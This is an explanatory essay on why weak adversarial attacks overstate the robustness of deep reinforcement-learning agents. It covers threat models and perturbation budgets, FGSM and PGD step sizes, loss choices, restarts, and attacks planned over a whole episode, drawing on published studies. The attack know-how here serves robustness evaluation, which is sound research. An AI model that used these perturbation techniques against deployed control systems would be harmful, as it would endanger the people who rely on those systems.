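# Why weak adversarial attacks overestimate the robustness of reinforcement-learning agents, and how to calibrate attack strength

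## What a robustness score under attack measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns a task by acting and receiving numerical rewards. The agent acts on an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a power grid. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in one episode (such as one game or one walk by a simulated robot).

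Someone who knows a neural network's parameters can compute a small change to its input, often too small for a person to notice, that produces a very different output. For an agent, the input is the observation, so such a change can cause a wrong action, and one wrong action can spoil the rest of an episode.

Researchers score an agent's robustness by exploiting this weakness. They freeze a trained agent's parameters, alter its observations while it runs, and compare the clean return (without an attack) with the attacked return. A high attacked return may mean that the agent withstands altered observations or that the attack was poor, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

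### What the attacker may do

A robustness evaluation needs a threat model, a statement of what sort of attacker the agent faces. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that a threat model covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and that without one, a claim of robustness tends to be either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

The goal here is to push the return as low as possible. The capability is an observation attack: the attacker changes what the agent sees and leaves the environment and the agent alone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, write $s$ for the true state and $\nu(s)$ for what the agent sees in its place. The agent acts on $\nu(s)$, but the environment carries on from $s$. They illustrate this with a car whose positioning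 system is slightly off: the car plans a route from the wrong spot and drives into a wall. The attacker must respect a bound at every step:

$$\|\nu(s)-s\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

$\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Under this norm, it limits how much each component of the observation can change, so the attacker may alter every pixel or sensor reading at once, each by up to $\epsilon$.

Results from different kinds of attack do not belong on the same scale. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) separates changes to observations from changes to the environment's dynamics, such as different physics. A changed observation matters only if it changes the agent's decision at that step, whereas changed dynamics alter the next state directly. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) lists further targets,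 including the reward signal, the agent's stored experience and its actuators. It also describes budgets that limit how many pixels the attacker may change or how often it may change a frame.

Evaluations usually assume that the attacker has white-box access, meaning access to the policy network and all its parameters, which a black-box attacker lacks. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption with the old security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. They concede that this kind of norm bound is a narrow model of real threats, but argue for keeping it because it is precise and because a system that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

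### The test beds

Three families of simulated tasks recur in this literature.

Atari games are the oldest of these environments. The agent plays from the screen and picks from a small set of discrete actions, such as moving up or firing. The observation is usually the last four frames in greyscale, each 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness rescaled to between 0 and 1, so the attacker has 28,224 numbers to alter. Zhang and colleagues set the Atari budget at 1/255, which is one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image.

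MuJoCo is a physics simulator. In its locomotion tasks, the agent moves a jointed body. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and Humanoid has arms as well. The agent sees a vector of quantities such as joint angles and velocities (17 numbers for Walker2d, 376 for Humanoid) and outputs continuous forces at the joints. Since angles and velocities have different units, researchers normalise the vector before they apply the budget. Common budgets are 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d.

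The DeepMind Control Suite uses the same simulator for different tasks. An agent can learn each task from the state vector or from camera images, which makes the suite useful for comparing the two kinds of input. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and a standard episode lasts 1,000 steps, so returns range from 0 to 1,000. Atari and MuJoCo returns have no such common scale.

### Worst-case return, and why a score can only sit above it

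Write $J(\pi,\nu)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under attack $\nu$, and $\mathcal{N}_\epsilon$ for the set of all attacks that the threat model permits at budget $\epsilon$. The worst-case return is the minimum over that set:

$$J^{*}_\epsilon(\pi)=\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}_\epsilon} J(\pi,\nu).$$

Any particular attack $A$ that an evaluator runs is one member of the set, and no member can lie below the minimum:

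$$J(\pi,A)\;\ge\;J^{*}_\epsilon(\pi)\quad\text{for every } A\in\mathcal{N}_\epsilon .$$

An agent's return under any attack is an upper bound on its robustness. The score overestimates robustness by $J(\pi,A)-J^{*}_\epsilon(\pi)$, which is zero for an optimal attack and positive for any other.

In principle one could compute the minimum. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, a step-by-step recursion over states converges to the value under the strongest attacker. But the recursion needs the most damaging permitted observation at every state, and nobody can search exhaustively for it among thousands of pixels or in a continuous state vector. Carlini and colleagues point out that a few hundred random samples give a fair estimate of average performance, but that no amount of plain sampling does this for the worst case. Their example is a system that fails once in a billion trials.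 A million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the failure.

The inequality concerns expected returns, but an evaluator has only an average over a finite number of episodes. Zhang and colleagues ran 50 episodes for each reported average. On Hopper, the clean returns of an ordinary agent had a standard deviation of about 542, so the standard error of the average was roughly 77. With ten episodes, the standard error would more than double. If an evaluator tries many attacks and keeps the one with the lowest average, that average is partly due to luck, so the evaluator should rerun the chosen attack on fresh episodes.

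A score under attack can, however, be a tight bound if the attack drives the return to its lowest possible value. In Pong, the worst possible result is a loss by 21 points. When Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary Pong agent, its return fell from 21 to −21. No attack could lower it further, so this score does not overestimate the agent's robustness. Such a collapse is conclusive evidence of vulnerability, whereas an agent that survives one attack may still fail under a stronger one.

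### A worked example

A hypothetical agent has a clean return of 3,000. Under three separate attacks within the same budget, its return is 2,700 for attack A, 1,900 for attack B and 900 for attack C.

An evaluator who runs only attack A can conclude that the agent's worst-case return is at most 2,700. The result shows that the agent keeps 90 per cent of its performance under attack A, but not that it does so under other attacks. Attack B lowers the upper bound to 1,900, so A's score was at least 800 too high. Attack C lowers the bound to 900, so A's score was at least 1,800 too high and B's at least 1,000. The evaluator can't tell from these results how far C's score overestimates the worst-case return, because a fourth attack might reduce the return to 850 or to 50.

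The average of the three returns, about 1,833, is of little use because adding a weak attack to the list could raise it without changing the agent.

Scores under attack are most misleading when used to compare agents, because each score is only an upper bound on an agent's worst-case performance. Suppose a second agent scores 1,500 under attack C. It looks more robust than the first, but its true worst case might be 300 while the first agent's is 900. Determining which agent is more robust also requires a lower bound, such as a certificate (a proven minimum for performance under every permitted attack).

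Real evaluations show spreads at least as wide. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks at the same budget against one ordinary agent with a clean return of 3,168. Random noise reduced the return to 2,915. An attack guided by the value estimates from the agent's own training reduced it to 1,799, and one that pushed the action as far as possible from its normal value reduced it to 1,505. The two strongest attacks reduced it to 779 and 734. A report based on random noise would have overestimated the agent's worst-case return by at least 2,181 points, and even 1,505 was more than double the lowest figure. The results split more sharply on Walker2d, where three of the five attacks left more than 4,400 of a clean 4,620 and the other two left a little over 900. An evaluator who ran only the three weaker attacks would have seen similar results from all of them and overestimated the worst-case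 return by about 3,500 points.

### The opposite error

The inequality holds only for attacks inside the permitted set. An attack outside it can drive the return below the true worst case for that set and make the agent look less robust than it is.

The simplest way to understate an agent's robustness is to exceed the attack budget, sometimes by accident. Suppose the threat model allows a perturbation of 0.075 on Hopper's normalised observations, but the evaluator applies 0.075 to the raw ones. For a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.1, that is a change of 0.75 in normalised units, ten times the allowed amount. Giving the attacker too much access has the same effect. For example, an attack computed from the network's gradients falls outside a threat model in which the attacker has never seen the network. A larger budget or greater access enlarges the set of permitted attacks, and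 the minimum score over a larger set can only be equal or lower. This is why, as Carlini and colleagues note, robustness to white-box attackers carries over to black-box ones, but not the reverse.

They ask attackers to test a defence under its stated threat model. In their view, breaking it by other means is still useful research because it may show that the defence has little practical worth, but it does not refute the defenders' claims.

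### Where the measurement and the warning came from

The practice dates from 2017. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three learning algorithms, then attacked their observations. They called their study the first of its kind, though Behzadan and Munir credit an earlier report of their own. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, borrowed from image classification. It computes how the network's loss $L$ changes with each pixel of the frame $x$, and shifts every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

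$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big).$$

In many cases a budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. That budget is about a quarter of one brightness level, so the change disappears when the frame is converted back to an ordinary 8-bit image. The result therefore assumes a threat model in which the attacker can alter the frame after its conversion to decimal numbers. An attacker who could only alter the stored image could not make this change.

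Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they chose a fast attack and accepted a lower success rate. That choice is sound for showing that agents are vulnerable, because success with a weak attack is even stronger evidence of vulnerability. The same results are much less reliable as a measure of how robust an agent is. Agents trained with TRPO and A3C seemed more resistant than those trained with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and takes the highest. But each result came from a one-step attack and ten episodes, so the study compared only rough upper bounds on robustness. Such a bound can be far too high if the attack fails for technical reasons. Because a DQN agent always takes its top action, the gradient of the loss on that choice is zero for almost every input. Plain FGSM would have changed nothing, and the attacked return would have equalled the clean one. The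 researchers avoided this by treating the action values as probabilities when they computed the attack.

A year later, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) made the warning explicit for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They distinguished a model's true adversarial risk, which is its expected loss under the worst permitted change to each input, from the loss that a particular attack causes. They called the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attack. This is the same gap as overestimation with the sign reversed, because an attacker raises a loss but lowers a return. They then attacked published defences again with stronger methods, including one that needs no gradients and instead estimates how to change the image by trying small random changes. Accuracy under attack fell from 75 per cent to below 10 for PixelDefend, from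 75 per cent to zero for a denoising defence, and from 36 per cent to below 1 for a defence that randomly transforms the image. Of the five defences in their summary, only adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, showed no large drop from its 47 per cent.

Uesato and colleagues remarked that their argument extends naturally to reinforcement learning, and recent measurements support this. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested an adversarially trained Walker2d agent whose return without attack was 5,781. They used three families of learned adversary, meaning attackers trained against the agent. For each family they trained hundreds of attackers, ran each for 1,000 episodes, and reported the lowest return. These returns were 4,701, 3,737 and 1,624. An evaluator who used only the weakest family,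 even with all 600 of its attackers, would have overestimated the agent's worst-case return by at least 3,077 points.

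## How steps, step size, loss and restarts weaken an attack on one observation

Two attacks with the same budget can leave an agent with very different returns, partly because of how well each attack chooses individual observations. At each time step, the attacker picks one altered observation that the budget allows. Gradient attacks define a loss, a number that rises as the agent's output moves away from its normal output, and search for the permitted observation with the highest loss. If the search fails, the agent receives a nearly harmless observation and looks robust.

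### One run of FGSM and PGD

Here $s$ is the clean observation, $\hat s$ is the altered one and $L(\hat s)$ is the loss. FGSM, the one-step attack that Huang and colleagues used on Atari agents, would find the highest loss within a distance $\epsilon$ of $s$ if the loss were linear in the observation. A neural network's loss is nonlinear, so the gradient at $s$ may poorly predict the loss a distance $\epsilon$ away.

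Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. (The attacker is climbing the loss, despite the name.)

$$\hat s_{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(\hat s_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(\hat s_k)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any component that has left the permitted range back to its nearest edge.

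For example, if a sensor reads 0.40, a budget of 0.05 lets the attacker show the agent any value from 0.35 to 0.45. The attacker takes four steps of 0.02, starting from the clean value. The gradient of the loss is positive at 0.40, 0.42 and 0.44, so the first two steps go to 0.42 and 0.44, and the third goes to 0.46, which the projection pulls back to 0.45. There the gradient is negative, because the loss peaked at a lower value, and the fourth step goes back to 0.43. An attacker who keeps the last value uses 0.43, but one who recorded the loss at each step can use the value with the highest loss. All the other components of the observation move at the same time by the same rule. The agent then acts on the altered observation, the environment moves on, and the attacker starts again with the next observation.

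An evaluator therefore has to choose a loss, a starting point, a step size, a number of steps and a number of restarts. A poor choice of any one can weaken the attack.

### The loss for discrete actions

An agent with discrete actions computes a score $z_a$ for each action, which for a DQN agent is the action's estimated value. The usual loss converts the scores into probabilities, as Huang and colleagues did, and applies the cross-entropy used in image classification:

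$$p_a=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}},\qquad L(\hat s)=-\log p_{a^*}(\hat s),$$

where $a^*$ is the action that the agent takes on the clean observation. The loss rises as $a^*$ becomes less probable. Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of it to attack Atari agents that they had trained to imitate another network. Their $a^*$ was the action of the imitated network.

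Cross-entropy has a weakness when one score is far above the rest. With two actions and a gap $g$ between their scores, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-g})$ and its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dg}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{g}}.$$

The slope is −0.27 at a gap of 1 and −0.000045 at a gap of 10. At a gap of 110 it is so small that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so −0.000045 produces the same step as −0.27. But the sign of zero is zero, so when the gradient is exactly zero, the attack leaves the observation unchanged, however vulnerable the agent is.

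This matters for DQN agents because the size of their scores depends on the size of the game's rewards. If someone multiplied all of an agent's scores by 100, it would take the same actions and be exactly as robust as before, but a gap of 1.1 would become a gap of 110 and the attack could stop working. An attacker can avoid the problem by using the gap itself as the loss:

$$L_{\text{gap}}(\hat s)=\max_{a\neq a^*} z_a(\hat s)-z_{a^*}(\hat s).$$

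The loss has a constant slope with respect to the gap, and the agent changes its action as soon as the loss becomes positive. Zhang and colleagues built their training penalty for DQN agents on this quantity.

### The loss for continuous actions

An agent that controls joint forces has no top action to dislodge. Its policy is typically a Gaussian distribution over actions, with a mean $\mu(s)$ that the network computes from the observation and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that does not depend on it. The attacker can maximise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two Gaussians with the same covariance it reduces to

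$$D(\hat s)=\tfrac12\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

This is the squared change in the mean action, with more weight on the components where the policy normally varies little. Zhang and colleagues call the attack that maximises it the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which cut their ordinary Hopper agent's return to 1,505.

A poor choice of loss can make an attack useless even if the search finds the loss's maximum. Agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm for continuous control, learn an estimate $V$ of the return from a given state. One attack looks for the permitted observation $\hat s$ with the lowest $V(\hat s)$. Zhang and colleagues object that $V(\hat s)$ estimates the return from being in $\hat s$, while the environment is still in $s$ and only the agent's action has changed. On Humanoid, their ordinary agent had a clean return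 of 5,271. Its return was 5,495 under the attack on $V$ and 1,140 under the MAD attack with the same budget.

### Why a divergence attack can't start from the clean observation

The MAD loss has a defect that shows up already with a single sensor reading and a single action. Let the policy be a Gaussian with mean $\mu(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the attacker change the reading by $\delta$. The divergence and its derivative are

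$$D(\delta)=\frac{\big(\mu(s+\delta)-\mu(s)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad D'(\delta)=\frac{\big(\mu(s+\delta)-\mu(s)\big)\,\mu'(s+\delta)}{\sigma^2}.$$

At $\delta=0$ the first factor of the derivative is $\mu(s)-\mu(s)=0$, so the derivative is zero no matter how sensitive the policy is. A divergence is never negative, and it equals zero when the two distributions are the same, so the clean observation is a minimum. Gradient ascent that starts there has no gradient to follow.

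With this loss, FGSM leaves the observation unchanged, and so does PGD started from the clean observation, no matter how many steps it takes. An evaluator who missed this would report perfect robustness. Cross-entropy with a fixed target action $a^*$ does not have this problem, because it compares the agent's output with a distribution that puts all its probability on $a^*$, not with the agent's own clean output. Replacing it with the divergence between the action probabilities for the clean and altered observations would bring the problem back.

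An attack that maximizes the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed Gaussian policies can avoid the zero gradient at $\delta=0$ by starting at another point. Suppose that $\mu(s+\delta)-\mu(s)=3\delta+20\delta^2$, the standard deviation is fixed at $\sigma=0.5$ and the budget is 0.1. At $\delta=0.001$, the slope of the divergence is already about 0.037. Signed gradient steps from there reach the edge of the budget, where the mean action has moved by one standard deviation.

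Andam and colleagues describe two ways to get off the flat point. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Zhang and colleagues use, starts at the clean observation but adds random noise to every step:

$$\hat s_{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(\hat s_k+\eta\nabla D(\hat s_k)+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\zeta\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\zeta$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\beta$ controls how strong the noise is. On the first step the gradient term is zero, so only the noise moves the observation. The alternative, power iteration, picks a random direction, computes the gradient a tiny distance along it, and jumps to the edge of the budget according to the gradient's signs. When Andam and colleagues tracked both methods on the same agent during training, one round of power iteration found larger divergences than ten steps of SGLD. Both fell short of an estimate from convex relaxation,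 a technique that computes bounds on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. That shortfall has two possible causes, since the relaxation can overestimate the true maximum and a search can only underestimate it.

Andam and colleagues also found a programming error in the noise term of SA-Reg, their name for Zhang and colleagues' training method. SA-Reg penalises an agent for changes in its policy under attack, so it must solve the same maximisation at every update. The original code multiplies the noise by an extra factor. Training starts with a tiny budget and raises it gradually, so the steps are very small at first. In that phase, they report, the faulty solver is nearly equivalent to plain gradient search from a point where the gradient is zero. It underestimates the divergence, so the agent receives too small a penalty. Developers of later robust-training methods built on this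 code, and most of their codebases inherited the error.

The error is in the solver used in training, so it affects how robust the resulting agents became. It is not evidence that any published scores under attack are wrong. Its practical effect is unclear, because Andam and colleagues do not report how much it reduced robustness. It evidently did not make the training useless, since in Zhang and colleagues' results, agents trained with SGLD kept more return under the strongest attack than agents trained with convex relaxation (1,403 versus 1,224 on Hopper, and 2,468 versus 2,076 on Walker2d). Still, anyone who reuses the solver to attack an agent should check that the altered observations differ from the clean ones.

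### Step size and the reach of the search

The step size and the number of steps together limit how far PGD can travel. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, published a software library and benchmark for attacks on reinforcement-learning agents. Its PGD takes $K=10$ steps of size $\epsilon/K$ by default, with a random start as an option. Ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ add up to exactly $\epsilon$. From the clean observation, a component can reach the edge of the budget only if its gradient has the same sign at all ten steps. If $m$ of the $K$ steps go the other way, the component ends at a distance of

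$$\epsilon\,\left|1-\frac{2m}{K}\right|$$

from its clean value. With two reversals in ten steps, it has used 60 per cent of the budget, and with five it is back where it started.

A component reaches the edge only if its gradient keeps the sign it had at the clean observation, which is the sign FGSM uses. On each component, this version of PGD therefore either ends where FGSM does or stops short of the edge. It can never reach the opposite edge, even if the loss is highest there. Taking more steps does not help, because each step shrinks in proportion. Stopping short is harmless when the loss peaks inside the permitted range, and PGD can find such a peak where FGSM would overshoot it. But when the peak lies at a corner of the range, the attack may be unable to reach it.

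An attack that takes $K$ steps of size $\epsilon/K$ can move each component by at most $\epsilon$, and a random start does not fix this. If a component starts on the opposite side of its clean value from the edge it needs to reach, that edge is more than $\epsilon$ away and the attack cannot reach it. For an observation with eight components, a uniformly random start leaves a given corner within reach with a probability of only 1/256. With steps of $2\epsilon/K$ or more, the search can cross the whole range from any start.

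The benchmark may contain an example of the problem. In LunarLander, the agent observes eight numbers, such as position and speed, and fires a spacecraft's engines to land it. Mohan and colleagues attacked a DQN agent at budgets from 0 to 0.05, with 120 episodes at each budget, and summarised the returns over all budgets as a fraction of the clean score. This fraction was 0.793 under FGSM and 0.848 under PGD. An evaluator who ran only PGD, supposedly the stronger attack, would have overestimated robustness by at least 0.055 on this scale.

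Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single gradient step is enough to push the observation across a sensitive decision boundary. That would explain why FGSM does damage, but not why PGD does less. One explanation is that their PGD is weak. Its small steps fall short of the full perturbation budget on every component whose gradient changes sign, while FGSM always uses the full budget. The other is that PGD maximizes the loss effectively, but the loss is a poor measure of harm. Both attacks make the agent's preferred action less probable at each time step, without accounting for how the replacement action affects the return. PGD could therefore reach a higher loss at every time step and still lead the agent to make less harmful mistakes.

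If PGD is weak, its loss on the same observations should often be lower than FGSM's, and larger steps should make it more damaging. If the problem is instead the loss function, PGD should already reach a higher loss than FGSM. Mohan and colleagues report only returns, so their results can't distinguish these explanations. They also give no error bars, so the difference of 0.055 could be partly due to chance.

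Their other agents show no consistent pattern. In the Highway driving simulation, a DQN agent kept 0.969 under FGSM and 0.989 under PGD, so FGSM again did more damage, as in LunarLander, but neither attack did much. The order reversed on the continuous version of LunarLander, where an agent trained with SAC, an algorithm for continuous actions, kept 0.967 under FGSM and only 0.590 under PGD. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness of such policies, which many small steps can exploit. A loss that is nearly flat around the clean observation would produce the same pattern, but they do not specify the loss they used for SAC. For continuous actions they also limit the overall length of the change instead of the size of each component, so the derivation above does not carry over directly. The SAC result still shows that FGSM alone is not always enough, because an evaluator who used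 only FGSM would have called a fragile agent robust.

### What more steps have shown on Atari

One way to check PGD is to run it for more steps. If the return keeps falling, the shorter attack was too weak. Zhang and colleagues raised the number of steps from 10 to 50 for the Atari agents they considered most robust, which they had trained with convex relaxation. Qu and colleagues made the same comparison on their own agents, including at a budget of 3/255, three times larger. The table gives the average returns.

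| Game | Zhang and colleagues, 1/255: 10 steps | 50 steps | Actions certified | Qu and colleagues, 3/255: 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| Bank Heist | 1,232 | 1,235 | 98.4% | 1,622 | 1,606 |
| Road Runner | 44,732 | 44,678 | 47.5% | 32,396 | 30,622 |
| Boxing | – | – | – | 79.0 | 77.6 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the extra steps did not reduce the returns further. How strongly this supports robustness in each game depends on the share of the agent's decisions that provably no attack within the budget could change, listed in the column of certified actions. On Pong and Freeway the share was 100 per cent, so the longer attack could not have succeeded, and its failure adds nothing to the proof. On Bank Heist the attack had almost no room to succeed. It seriously tested the agent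 only on Road Runner, where more than half of the decisions lacked a certificate.

The check would have been more useful on the Atari agents that Zhang and colleagues trained with PGD as the solver, because none of those agents' decisions had a certificate. Under the 10-step attack, these agents scored 21 on Pong, 23.7 on Freeway, 1,006 on Bank Heist and 20,402 on Road Runner. Zhang and colleagues report no 50-step results for them, and a longer attack might have done more damage. Their comparison also includes an earlier defence whose published results came from a 4-step attack. They point out that this attack is weaker, so the table overstates the earlier defence's robustness relative to theirs.

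At the larger budget, Qu and colleagues found that all five returns were lower with 50 attack steps than with ten. The drops are small, at most about 6 per cent, and most could individually be due to chance. On Road Runner, for example, the average return fell by 1,774, but the two averages have standard errors of roughly 800 and 1,000. Still, the fact that all five returns fell is weak evidence that ten steps were not quite enough. At a budget of 1/255, the returns moved in no consistent direction.

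Qu and colleagues' attack starts at the clean observation and limits each step to $\epsilon/K$, so fifty steps cover no more distance than ten. Using fifty steps follows the curve of the loss more closely, but it doesn't test whether the search needed to move farther or start elsewhere. Extra steps also can't help much if the gradient is uninformative. Qu and colleagues train their agents to have wide gaps between action scores and small gradients with respect to the observation, and say that weaker gradient information makes harmful changes harder to generate. They also argue, citing earlier work, that wide gaps reduce the risk of gradient masking, in which harmful inputs exist but the gradient does not lead to them. Similar results at 10 and 50 steps are therefore consistent with both a robust agent and gradient masking.

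### Restarts

PGD climbs to a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be the highest. In the Gaussian example above, where the mean action changes by $3\delta+20\delta^2$, the loss has two peaks within the budget, a divergence of 0.5 at $\delta=0.1$ and a divergence of 0.025 at $\delta=-0.075$. Any run that starts below zero ends at the lower peak, so a run with a uniformly random start misses the higher peak half the time.

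A restart repeats the run from a new random point, and the attacker keeps the result with the highest loss. If a single run finds the best peak with probability $p$, then $R$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^R$. For $p=0.5$, five runs reduce the chance of a miss to about 3 per cent. For $p=0.1$, ten runs still miss 35 per cent of the time, and it takes 29 to reduce the chance of a miss below 5 per cent. For a real agent, $p$ is unknown and can differ from one observation to the next.

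A strong attack requires a lot of computation because the attacker must repeat it at every decision. Ten restarts of ten steps require 100 gradient computations per observation, where FGSM needs one. Over 50 episodes of 1,000 time steps, that is 5 million computations instead of 50,000. The attacker can run the restarts for one observation in parallel, but must attack the time steps of an episode in order, because each observation depends on the previous action. An attacker of an image classifier can also stop as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong. There is no equivalent stopping point for an agent with continuous actions, and for one with discrete actions, a changed action may do no harm.

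The case for restarts comes mainly from image classification. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach et al., 2018) re-examined defences that had looked strong under PGD with standard settings. Some of them only made the loss harder to maximize, and PGD with more steps, a tuned step size and many restarts removed most of their apparent robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) then tried to remove the need for manual tuning. Its Auto-PGD (APGD) attack begins with large steps and checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising. If it is not, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. The paper pairs APGD with a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled, which addresses the flattening of cross-entropy. The full test, AutoAttack, combines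 versions of APGD with two other attacks, one of which needs no gradients. It lowered the reported robustness of many published image classifiers.

These results show that poor attack settings can hide a classifier's weaknesses, but not how large this effect is for agents. Mohan and colleagues offer a random start as an option but don't report what difference it makes, and Qu and colleagues' attack runs only once, starting from the clean observation.

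Restarts may also help less against agents than against classifiers. In classification, a higher loss on an image brings the attacker closer to the goal, a wrong label. An agent's attacker wants a low return, and the restart with the highest loss need not be the one that lowers the return most. Suppose an agent's best action would lead to a return of 100, action $b$ to 99 and action $c$ to 20. One restart finds an observation that reduces the best action's probability to 5 per cent and makes the agent choose $b$, for a cross-entropy loss of 3.0. Another reduces it only to 30 per cent but makes the agent choose $c$, for a loss of 1.2. The attacker keeps the first result because its loss is higher, so the return falls by 1 instead of 80. Adding restarts can therefore raise the return under attack, and an evaluator should also keep the results from runs with fewer restarts.

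The theory connects the two quantities in one direction only. Zhang and colleagues proved that an attack's damage to the expected return from any state is at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}$$

times the largest change that it can make to the policy. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value, the discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count, and the change in the policy is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. If no permitted observation changes the policy much, the return is safe. A large change guarantees no damage at all. The bound is also very loose: with $\gamma=0.99$ the multiplier is 19,802 times $R_{\max}$, while an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 has at most 100 points of discounted return to lose. The bound is informative for such an agent only if the policy changes by less than about half a per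 cent. To prefer action $c$ over action $b$, an attacker needs an estimate of how each action affects later rewards, and a loss that measures only the change in the agent's output does not contain one.

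## Attacks that plan over a whole episode

An attacker who knows which action would most reduce the agent's reward can still attack badly, because the harm an action does depends on what the attacker does at later steps. The largest change to the current action may even send the agent somewhere that further attacks can do little harm.

### A two-step example

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves, using small decision problems, that several common attacks can fail to find the strongest attack. The following example adds numbers to one of these problems.

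An agent comes to a junction. If it turns off, it collects 60 and the episode ends. If it continues, it reaches a second junction, where the right choice pays 100 and the wrong one pays nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent continues and $q$ the probability that it then chooses correctly. The expected return is

$$J=100\,pq+60\,(1-p).$$

Without an attack, $p$ and $q$ are both 0.9. The attacker can set either probability to any value from 0.1 to 1 by altering what the agent sees.

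| Attack | $p$ | $q$ | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 87 |
| Greedy: change the action as much as possible at both junctions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 55 |
| Wait: attack only at the second junction | 0.9 | 0.1 | 15 |
| Best: encourage the agent to continue, then attack | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

The greedy attack makes the agent turn off at the first junction nine times out of ten and collect 60, so the attacker rarely gets to act at the second junction, where the agent can lose the most. Leaving the first observation alone does far more damage, and the best attack makes the agent even more likely to take its normal action at the first junction. An evaluator who ran only the greedy attack would overestimate the worst-case return by 45.

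The greedy attack would still choose badly even if the attacker knew exactly how much reward the agent could expect from each action. Without an attack, continuing is worth 90 on average and turning off is worth 60, so an attacker who steers the agent towards the less valuable action also makes it turn off. But continuing is worth only 10 if the attacker acts again at the second junction, so making the agent turn off leaves it with more reward than letting it continue and attacking it there.

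### Attacks that treat each step separately

Random noise requires no planning, training, or access to the agent's network. It does harm only if it happens to point in a damaging direction.

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack needs access to the policy network, but it also requires no training. Its search can stall at the clean observation, and even a successful search can find a harmless change. At the first junction, for example, the largest possible change is to cut $p$ from 0.9 to 0.1, which is the same mistake the greedy attacker makes.

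Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) took later rewards into account in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*. They objected that the attack of Huang and colleagues makes the agent's best action less likely, which need not make its worst action more likely. They defined the worst action in state $s$ as the one with the lowest $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return if the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and then carries on as usual. The agent learns this estimate during training, and the attacker uses it. A DQN agent's network computes it directly, while some algorithms for continuous control train a separate network, called the critic, to compute it.

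Pattanaik and colleagues gave two versions of this critic-based attack. In the simpler one, the attacker draws several random perturbations, finds the action the agent would take under each, and keeps the perturbation whose action has the lowest value. In the other, the attacker follows the gradient of a cross-entropy loss to make the worst action more probable. Their objective, which they called optimal, is optimal only for making the agent take the worst action at the current step. They assumed that the agent was trained well enough for its $Q$ values to be close to correct.

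Relying on the agent's critic is a weak point of this attack, as Zhang and colleagues explained in 2020. If the critic is inaccurate or its gradients are uninformative, the attacker has no useful direction to follow and the agent looks robust. But an agent with a separate critic does not use it when acting, so ruining the critic after training would raise the agent's score under this attack without changing its behavior.

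They also found an error in the original formula, which evaluates the action as if the altered observation were the true state. The corrected attack keeps the true state $s$ in the value function and alters only the agent's input:

$$\hat s=\arg\min_{\hat s\in B(s)} Q\big(s,\pi(\hat s)\big),$$

where $B(s)$ is the set of observations that the budget allows. PPO agents have no $Q$ function at all, only the state value $V$, so an attacker who relies on their critic must fall back on the attack on $V$ that failed on Humanoid.

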